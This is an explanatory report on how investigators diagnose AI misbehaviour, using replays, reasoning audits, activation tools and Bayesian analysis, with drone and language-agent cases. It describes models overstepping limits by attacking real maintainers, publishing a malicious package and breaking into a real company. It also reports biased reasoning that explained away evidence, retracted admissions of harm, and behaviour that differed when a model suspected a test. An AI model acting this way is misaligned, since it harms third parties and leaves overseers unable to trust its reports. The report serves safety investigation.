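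Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with an instruction to undo what the model had already done to the maintainers. The model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition was far more effective than 16 facts that implied the same thing, though it was not reliable. A model whose goal was to harm the maintainer as an end in itself would have had little reason to stop in the other 22 runs.

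The investigators acknowledge that people usually put limits in the developer's or user's instructions, not in a summary. The source of a statement can change how a model responds to it. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models corrected a false claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it came from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. The same prohibition from an operator might therefore have stopped more than 22 of the 25 runs.

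A later test by Anthropic, called Siren, suggests that clear rules help make agents safer, but Anthropic changed several things at once, so an investigator could not tell which change had worked. The test gave agents some impossible tasks in a deliberately weak enclosure, with useful passwords and services just outside. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reports that Mythos 5 misused these in 25.8% of scenarios. The rate fell to 0.1% after Anthropic described the enclosure's limits, set six rules, asked the agent to stop if something was missing and gave it a way to report weaknesses.

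### Why the investigators suspect biased reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, then examined its arguments. They compiled 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. That argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

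The investigators conclude that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", here meaning that it reached the conclusion that would let it finish the task. All the invalid arguments they found supported the claim that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It stated that the maintainer was simulated more and more often as the attack went on. Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from those 25 runs and judged that the new evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neither way in 6 and towards a link in only 1.

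The one-sidedness of the model's errors is weaker evidence of a bias towards finishing the task than it looks, because the maintainer was real and readers are less likely to judge an argument invalid when its conclusion is true. A useful control would be an exercise in which the target is a planted character and attacking it doesn't help with the task. If the model's errors then went in the other direction, or in both, the case for that bias would be much stronger.

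Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that accept a false conclusion when acting on it completes the task. They call their evidence relatively indirect. They had the model's behaviour and reasoning, but no detailed information about its training and no experiments that altered the training to see whether the bias changed. Anthropic, which does have the training records, saw similar persistence when it re-ran an earlier incident with edited evidence. It couldn't identify a single root cause either.

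### A hundred other scenarios

Investigators who replay one incident many times still learn about only one situation. AISI therefore generated 100 scenarios, each with a simulated security challenge, a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach that target. It ran eight models through the scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

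| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
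| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 was the worst of the eight models, but six of them made at least one attempt, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model or one company. The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked impractical, so it might do worse in a scenario where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 may also look better than it is, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

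Every scenario began with failed attempts, so the comparison doesn't measure how often these models attack outsiders when the permitted route works. An investigator could learn more by making the challenge solvable. If the attacks then disappeared, the obstacle would be part of the cause.

### How many runs are enough

Three attacks in 25 runs is a rate of 12%, but another 25 runs might easily produce one attack or six. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The simplest formula fails with so few attacks. It gives a range from −1% to 25%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

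centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.12 and n = 25, the centre is 17.1% and the half-width is 12.9%, so the interval is about 4% to 30%. For 25 attacks in 25 runs, it is 87% to 100%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance can't plausibly explain the effect of the "DO NOT ATTACK" section. But the true attack rate with that section in place might be one run in 25 or nearly one in three, and a commander would probably treat those two rates differently.

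When two rates are closer together, the number of runs needed grows quickly. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of announcing one that doesn't exist.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 60% and 32% | 46 |
| 12% and 4% | 177 |
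| 20% and 10% | 197 |
| 8% and 7% | about 10,900 |

AISI ran more than enough scenarios to distinguish Mythos 5 from GPT-6 Astra, but far too few to rank Opus 4.8 against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. Running 100 scenarios five times each therefore provides less information than running 500 different scenarios once. This hardly matters for comparing Mythos 5 with Astra, because even 100 independent runs of each would be more than enough.

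Even with no attacks in 300 runs, the underlying rate for Opus 5.5 could be about 1%. If investigators try 20 irrelevant changes and test each at the 5% level, they should expect one to look important by chance. They should write down beforehand which changes they consider serious candidates, and repeat any surprising result with fresh runs.

### Replaying a weapon

Investigators can replay a drone's sensor data, even though its policy has no summary to edit and can't answer questions. They put the same type of onboard computer on a bench, load the exact model file, and feed it the recorded camera frames, satellite positions and motion readings at their original speed. The hardware matters because different chips round numbers differently and an overheated processor may skip frames. The computer in the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia is a commercial product, so anyone with the files and recordings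 could set up the bench cheaply.

If a command appears in the drone's log but not in the replay, an intruder may have sent it, or investigators may have missed an input or a stored value. Many navigation filters and some policies carry information from one moment to the next, so the replay has to begin well before the turn, preferably at takeoff.

Investigators can also edit the recording, for example by painting the truck out of one frame, and compare the next command with the original. This is a sound test of a single command, but it stops being valid once the new command would have moved the aircraft somewhere else. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second and the edit changes its heading by 10 degrees. It should be about 3.5 metres from the recorded path after one second and about 35 metres after ten. The recording still shows the view from the old path, so the policy is responding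 to images that the camera would not have captured on the new one.

Language-model agents have the same problem, which is why AISI needed a simulator to respond to commands that the model had never issued in the incident. Canale and Soulis avoided guesswork because their agents worked in an artificial office whose software computes the correct response to any action. No one has such software for a battlefield, so investigators need to connect the drone's onboard computer to a flight simulator that generates new camera images and sensor readings as the drone moves.

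Investigators should first check that the simulator reproduces several ordinary flights, and then that it reproduces the drone leaving its area. If the drone never leaves its area in 50 unedited runs, the simulator lacks something that mattered in the real flight, and the edited runs can't identify the cause. If investigators use the simulator in which the manufacturer trained the policy, they also need to build new scenes, because the flaw may not show up in the original ones.

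The edited situation must also be one that could have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about repairing an agent's history while leaving the world in the state the error produced. If investigators delete a wrong turn from a planning agent's log but start the simulation with the drone already across the border, the log no longer matches the drone's position. They should either restart from before the turn or change both the log and the drone's position.

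Published research offers few ready-made methods for trained policies. One type searches for a situation similar to the recorded one in which the policy would have acted differently. But *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied such methods only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games, so weapons investigators will mostly have to design their own changes.

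A real flight removes the doubts about the simulator. Investigators can fly a sister drone with an inert payload over a test range set up with a similar road and truck. Such flights are expensive, so there won't be many. If the drone behaves properly on ten out of ten flights, the 95% interval for its departure rate still extends to about 28%. A few flights are therefore better for confirming a departure that happens on nearly every simulator run than for showing that a rare one no longer happens.

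### Systems that recognise a simulation

A replay is less informative if the system behaves differently because it is in a replay. For this reason, AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident. In the 100-scenario comparison, Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models did so in less than 10%.

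This can bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are fictional may attack more readily than it would in reality, so Astra's 32% may be too high. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, even if nobody could be hurt. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models considered it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much those models have improved and how much they have become better at noticing tests.

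A model's statement that its surroundings are simulated is weak evidence that it would behave well in real ones. In the original incident, Mythos 5 made such statements about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its models expressed the same belief in 0.76% of everyday internal traffic. They recommend treating harmful conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right when investigating a departure that has already happened in the real world, because the replay isn't the only evidence that the system can behave this way.

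Investigators can measure how realistic a simulation is by mixing its logs with real ones and asking models to tell them apart. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* describes a check of this kind, in which models did little better than guessing when they tried to distinguish simulated coding sessions from real ones recorded at AISI. The check covers only the simulated surroundings, so a strange enough task can still reveal to the model that it is being tested.

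A drone's policy can respond differently to simulated images than to real ones, even though it has no way to report the difference. Simulated images may lack dust on the lens, motion blur or sensor noise, and a network may have learned to fly differently without them. To check, investigators can build a simulated copy of a scene the drone filmed and compare the policy's commands for the two versions. If the commands differ, the investigators need to make the simulated images more realistic before drawing conclusions from the replays.

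Investigators should also set the simulator's clock and coordinates to match the flight's. Otherwise, a backdoor triggered by a specific date or place could go undetected however many replays they run.

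## Reading the system's stated reasons and its internals

Unlike an autopilot, a language-model agent leaves evidence in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts. Investigators can read this text, question a copy of the model, and use interpretability methods to examine what the network represents internally. Anthropic did all three in 2026 after its models broke into real companies' computers, and changed its diagnosis as a result.

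### What a chain of thought can leave out

A chain of thought is faithful if it includes the considerations that actually determined what the model did. Researchers can test this by adding a consideration to the prompt. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for their answers.

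Those models are old now, and a quiz question needs less written reasoning than a long task does. An agent that has to plan fuel for six drones will probably write down some of the numbers. Its reasoning is therefore better evidence of its plan than of its motive. If it writes that it is extending the search area because of a request in the weather bulletin, investigators know that it read the bulletin. They still need a replay without the bulletin to find out whether the agent would have extended the area anyway.

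Investigators should also ask whether the model's training rewarded or penalised its reasoning text. If it did, the model may have learned to write acceptable reasons while acting as before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of the company's training runs to reward or penalise reasoning text. Only the training records can show whether a particular model was affected.

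### The diagnosis of July 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

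Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and broke into the real company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that this one was real.

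Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the scaffolding around a model. Anthropic said that, given their instructions, the models were arguably reasonable to assume that what they found was part of the exercise. It was also somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped on its own.

The July report already included some of the evidence against this reading. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026.

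By 31 August Anthropic had added two failures of the models themselves to its diagnosis, motivated reasoning and recklessness, though it was still unsure whether the models had knowingly disregarded the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, confirmed both failures and renamed the first "biased reasoning". Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It still regarded the open internet connection as the immediate cause, but the new diagnosis added an explanation of why the models kept going once they were connected.

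### Comparing the reasoning with the evidence

Anthropic began by reading what each model wrote before each action. Mythos 5 explained away almost every sign that it was on the real internet. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. In five places, it wrote that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. None of these remarks came just before a harmful action, so they are only weak evidence that it didn't care about the difference.

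To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real, the investigators showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be such evidence. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly treated only 1% as evidence of real systems, described 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

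That contrast compares answers to a direct question with remarks the model made unprompted. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because the reasoning took a position on about 73% of the outputs and called nearly all of them simulated. A better objection is that the copies hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access. Anyone who had read it would reasonably need more evidence to believe a website was real. Giving the copies that instruction along with each output would show how much of the gap its absence explains.

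(The 1% also needs checking. Anthropic describes it as three cases out of all the actions, but the run had nearly 1,900 actions, and three of those would be less than 0.2%. The percentage presumably refers to a smaller set.)

The internal research model did better. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. In its reasoning, it classified 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while separate copies classified 66% as real. When the investigators replayed the period, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so its original conclusion wasn't a rare error.

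A persuasive chain of thought can also mislead its readers. Anthropic used a language model as an automated monitor to review the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning. Human readers may be misled just as easily, so at least one member of an inquiry should classify the actions as inside or outside the task before reading the reasons for them.

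### Questioning the model afterwards

Investigators can cut off a saved transcript at any point, add a question and let the model answer. They can then discard the answer and ask again in different words, which they can't do with a human witness.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around the time the model published the package. Evidence that the systems were real grew throughout this period, which suggests that the model's answers changed because of its progress on the attack, not because of what it observed.

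The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% when the question called the answer a private note. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back such concerns when communicating with people. But asking for a private note may suggest to the model that it has something to confess. Investigators could check this by asking for private notes about plainly harmless actions.

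When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Its contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what it believed, and we can't tell from the answers alone which one was.

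Opus 4.7, by contrast, answered 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model always conceded that it didn't. The question strongly suggested that answer, so the concession shows that Opus 4.7 could recognise the problem once someone pointed it out, but not that it knew during the attack.

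Anthropic found that the wording of a question considerably affected the answer. "What's going on?" often produced a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Investigators should therefore write several versions of each question beforehand, including some that suggest the opposite answer, and report the answers to all of them.

### What made each model stop

Anthropic's counterfactual tests, which it calls resampling, don't depend on the model's account of itself. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the investigators added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs.

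A single line stating that the host was live on the public internet had much more effect. After reading it, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The false belief mattered somewhat, since an unambiguous correction changed what the model did. But a model that cared enough about the risk should have stopped, or at least checked, when it wrote that the target might be real.

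The internal research model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, turned out to be unusual. When the investigators resumed from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94%. If the chances were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

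This model was also much more willing to give up when it had a way to do so. The investigators added an instruction that it could end the task with a particular command, without penalty, if its surroundings had failed. It then abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. (In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later and has studied less, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times, but a misconfiguration stopped the command from working.)

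Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, and further proof made little difference. It acted against the company in 69% of unedited runs and in 67% after the investigators added a registration record for a business several years old. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read and changed nothing. A note from the operator forbidding access lowered the rate to zero.

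| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its reasoning called the target | Part of a simulation | Part of a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company | A real company taking part in the exercise |
| Evidence it called real, during the run and in isolation | 1% and 79% | 31% and 66% | It already accepted that the target was real |
| What stopped the attack in replays | A plain statement that the host was live | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real, or a way to give up | A note forbidding access |
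| Main failure | Bias, and continuing despite possible harm | Bias towards finishing the task | Assuming it had permission |

The three attacks looked similar, and the same company had trained all three models, but each needs a different fix. Telling Opus 4.7 that its targets were real would not have helped.

Anthropic also found an effect it calls momentum. The investigators inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The turns in between seem to come from the original run, which had no reminder. If so, the history showed the model already ignoring the reminder, which might make it more likely to ignore it again. In a live run, the model would have stopped 90% of the time right after the reminder, before such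 a history could develop.

The company's October analysis of the AISI incident gives stronger evidence of momentum. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning in the model's notes before the attack began reduced attacks from 83% of replays to 13%. Once the attack was under way, explicit evidence that the developers were real increased how often the model stopped only from 2% of replays to 5%. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0 to 13% of replays from the same point.

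Anthropic's replays, like AISI's, used simulated replies and began partway through a run that already contained bad behaviour. The company acknowledges that this may have affected the results. Placing a neutral phrase at the start of the internal model's reasoning raised its stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so investigators need a neutral control like this before they attribute an edit's whole effect to its content.

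### Reading the activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for thoughts that the models hadn't written down. Both use activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "probably".

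Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the surroundings were real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real one. The lens also showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the surroundings as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

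The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder gives a "real" reading when the internet is simulated. If that false-positive rate were 15%, about 35 of the 234 actions would get a "real" reading by chance, and the observed 44 would be unremarkable. If it were 2%, chance would explain only about five. Both rates are invented for illustration. Running the autoencoder on transcripts from a properly sealed exercise would measure the actual rate.

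The descriptions can also be wrong because the tool sometimes makes things up. For 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that it was rationalising, for instance by "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated when the tool produced that phrase, so the phrase may describe only that argument. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state. It trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

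Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, but Anthropic's tools may not be good enough to detect such awareness. This finding would not satisfy an investigator who needs to know whether a model lied.

### Looking for the origin in training

Biased reasoning during an attack doesn't show where the bias came from, so Anthropic searched its training data. Between about 2% and 4% of the training episodes it checked contained milder forms of this reasoning, in which a model recognised a rule but gave reasons for not following it. The most common reason was that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. These milder forms didn't become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't consistently rewarding them. It is unclear how closely they relate to the severe form in the incident.

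About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes resembled the incident more closely. In these, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or program was simulated. Many involved tasks whose intended solution was unavailable because of a flaw. The websites really were simulated, so the belief was correct in training and became false only on the open internet, which resembles goal misgeneralisation. However, such episodes became rarer during training.

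The best causal evidence comes from changing the training. Anthropic has training tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately and reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake.

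In a later experiment, the researchers took a copy of the model from halfway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a ten-point scale where ten is worst, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 ended at 4.1. Leaving the tasks out therefore probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although the released version's training had also penalised unnecessary questions, which might have encouraged it to continue without asking.

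To test the effect of rewarding cheating, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could score well without doing the work properly. It then ran the model in a simplified simulation of the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, whose motive is still in dispute. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, ever did. Training that rewards cheating can therefore produce this kind of behavior, but the experiment doesn't establish that such training caused the incidents.

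Anthropic concluded that there was no single identifiable root cause, and it found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, so the search does not seem to reflect a goal of its own. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours with open internet access, which would have given a model plenty of opportunity to pursue an unrelated goal. This behavior belongs to the weakest of the three grades described earlier, in which a system pursues its assigned task by forbidden means.

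The tendency does extend beyond hacking exercises. In programming tasks that a model couldn't finish without crossing the limits of its enclosure, Mythos 5 tried to cross them in 59% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in none. (Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but its own chart gives an older model, Sonnet 4.6, a rate of 70%.)

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the hacking incidents. Anthropic agreed in September to let it examine the transcripts and interview employees for at least eight weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to establish which motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI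 in research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

### Searching for an objective that someone has hidden

These methods are hard to judge from real incidents because nobody knows the true cause. Researchers can instead test them by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to find it.

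Anthropic researchers and their collaborators ran such an auditing game in 2025. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted an automated grader would score highly, using invented documents that described the grader's supposed preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

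Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried unusual prompts, and used a tool that separates activations into recognisable features. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the objective. One model and four teams are too few to establish which kind of access mattered, but the result is consistent with the case for preserving weights and training records early in an inquiry.

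AuditBench, published in 2026, extends the idea to 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, which the models don't disclose when asked. An AI agent audits the models. Some tools that produced useful evidence by themselves did little to help the agent reach the right conclusion, so showing that a tool can detect something is weak evidence that an inquiry using it will succeed. How researchers had planted a behaviour also affected how hard it was to find.

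Auditors in these games know there is something to find. After a departure there may be no hidden objective, and a team that keeps looking may convince itself that it has found one. Investigators could guard against this by also examining a clean model without knowing which is which.

### Finding a goal in a network that writes nothing

A flight policy can't explain its reasons or answer questions, but its activations may still show what it is steering towards. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout.

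The network was of a type common in image recognition. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels, and each cell of a grid corresponds roughly to one part of the picture. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese. When they left the picture unchanged but raised the activation in one cell, as if the cheese were there, the network often headed for that spot instead. When they subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the activations, the network largely behaved as if there were no cheese.

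The edits are better evidence than a correlation because they changed where the network went. But they gave only partial control, and the network was easier to steer towards some locations than others. The pull towards the corner also remained, since the edits affected only the cheese.

Investigators could try the same thing with the drone that followed a road across a border to a truck, replaying the recorded camera frames to look for channels that track the truck or the end of the road. If shifting the activity in the truck channels makes the policy turn towards the new position, it was steering by the truck. If only the road channels have that effect, the case for a learned goal of reaching road ends becomes much stronger. If neither has an effect, a stored coordinate is more likely. An edit that is too large can push the network into a state it would never reach in flight, so the team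 should first check that edits of the same size to unrelated channels don't also turn the drone.

Like moving the truck in a simulator, this method can't show whether the goal was intended.

### Which methods would work on a drone

| Method | Small vision network or flight policy | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a chain of thought | No | Yes, if someone saved it |
| Asking follow-up questions | No | Yes |
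| Turning activations into words | Not with the tools Anthropic used | Yes, but the descriptions can be wrong |
| Judging evidence in isolation | Yes, by clearing any memory and showing one frame | Yes |
| Replaying with edits | Yes, with a simulator | Yes |
| Editing activations | Yes | Yes, though concepts are harder to locate than positions in an image |
| Searching the training data and retraining | Yes | Yes, with the developer's help |

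Judging evidence in isolation works on a drone only if the policy carries information from one moment to the next. Suppose such a policy turned the drone east at 14:03. Investigators clear the policy's memory, show it the frame from 14:03 and record its command. If it commands the same turn, something in that frame is probably enough to cause it. If it commands straight flight, earlier frames had affected its response, and investigators can restore them a few seconds at a time until the turn comes back.

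Small networks are easier to study in some ways. A team can record every activation for a whole flight and run thousands of edits on an ordinary computer, but it needs the exact weights file used on that flight.

If investigators gave the flight recording to a language model and asked why the drone turned, the answer would be a guess about another system, though it might suggest something to test. If the drone had a language model planning its mission and a separate policy flying it, the planner's chain of thought could explain the orders it gave, but not a turn that the policy made without an order.

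## Weighing the explanations

Few of the results investigators have by this stage fit only one explanation. The table compares what the five explanations predict. The replays it lists run in a simulator with working hardware and true satellite positions, so a drone that broke off its mission because of a broken part or false signals should usually fly normally in them.

| Test | Fault or automatic routine | Human order or setting | Interference in the field | Tampered model | Learned goal |
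|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and timeline | A fault or routine comes first | The order or file leads where the drone went | Often a lost link | Normal | Normal |
| Signal and camera checks | May fail | Pass | Usually fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model's file and history | Clean | Clean | Clean | May reveal the tampering | Clean, though training may contain a stand-in |
| Replay with the original order | Usually flies normally | Departs | Usually flies normally | Departs if the trigger is present | Departs |
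| Replay with a corrected order | Usually flies normally | Flies normally | Usually flies normally | Departs | Usually departs |
| Replay with the supposed target moved | Usually flies normally | Flies to the old place | Usually flies normally | Follows the target, if trained to seek it | Follows the target |

The entries are tendencies, so a team has to combine them, usually with Bayes' rule, the standard method. The team first gives each explanation a starting probability. For each test, it estimates how likely the actual result would be if that explanation were true (the likelihood). It then multiplies each explanation's starting probability by its likelihoods and scales the products so that they add up to 100%.

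### A worked case

Suppose a drone has left its patrol area and flown to a truck. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Fault | Order error | Field interference | Learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 45% | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Satellite position agrees with the motion sensors | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| No record of a fault or lost link | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
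| Replay reproduces the departure | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Departure persists with a corrected order | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Probability after four tests | 3% | 37% | 2% | 59% |

For the learned goal, the product is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.026. The four products add up to about 0.044, and 0.026 is 59% of that. (The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The first three tests nearly rule out a fault and interference, but they can't distinguish an order error from a learned goal because both would produce the same results. An order error is therefore still five times as likely as a learned goal (80% to 16%). The fourth test makes the learned goal more likely, so the conclusion depends heavily on how well the team corrected the order. If the team may have clarified the wrong line, a drone with an order error might still depart 40% of the time instead of 10%,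 and the final probability of a learned goal would be 28%.

For a fifth test, the team moves the truck in the simulator, and the drone follows it. The likelihood of this result is 0.1 for a fault, 0.1 for an order error, 0.2 for interference and 0.8 for a learned goal. The figure for a fault allows for a detector that mistakes the truck for a real target. The probability of a learned goal rises to about 92%.

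A team that started with 0.5% for a learned goal, and divided the rest in the same proportions, would get only about 51% from the same five results. There is little public data on weapons to show which starting figure is better, so it helps to report the strength of the evidence separately, as a ratio that readers can apply to any starting odds. The last two tests each favour a learned goal over an order error by a factor of eight, and the other three favour neither, so the five together favour a learned goal by 64 to 1.

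The example has left out a tampered model. If a saboteur trained the drone to seek such trucks, all five likelihoods would be the same as for a learned goal. If the team gives tampering a starting probability of 1%, taken from the share for faults, then after five tests a learned goal has a probability of about 77% and tampering about 15%. The ratio is still five to one, and more flights of this kind would not change it.

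Evidence about the model's history can help show whether someone sabotaged it. Suppose the team starts with a 15% probability of sabotage and searches the training data. The search has a 50% chance of finding a batch of suspicious examples if there was sabotage, and a 1% chance if there wasn't. Finding such a batch would raise the probability of sabotage to about 90%. Finding nothing would lower it only to about 8%, because the search would miss half of all sabotage.

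### Tests that share a weakness

Multiplying likelihoods can count the same evidence twice. To avoid this, each likelihood should be the chance of a test result given both the explanation and the earlier results. Teams often estimate each likelihood separately, which is safe only if the tests can't go wrong for the same reason.

In the worked case, the last two tests use the same simulator. Suppose the order really was wrong, but the simulator draws trucks so badly that the policy turns towards them. The drone would keep departing after the team corrected the order, and it would follow the truck when the team moved it. The second misleading result would therefore be likely given the first. If that chance is 0.6 instead of 0.1, the probability that a learned goal explains the departure falls from 92% to about 67%.

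Both of the first two tests also rely on the drone's log, which an intruder may have rewritten. Evidence from outside the log, such as a ground radar track or a real test flight, adds more than another test that relies on the log.

### When every other test comes back negative

Investigators who find no fault, bad order or interference cannot safely conclude that the AI's own goals explain what it did. In the worked case, the first two tests found nothing wrong with the navigation or the equipment, but the probability of a learned goal rose only from 5% to 13%. It became the leading explanation because later tests supported its predictions that the drone would keep going under a clearer order and would follow the truck.

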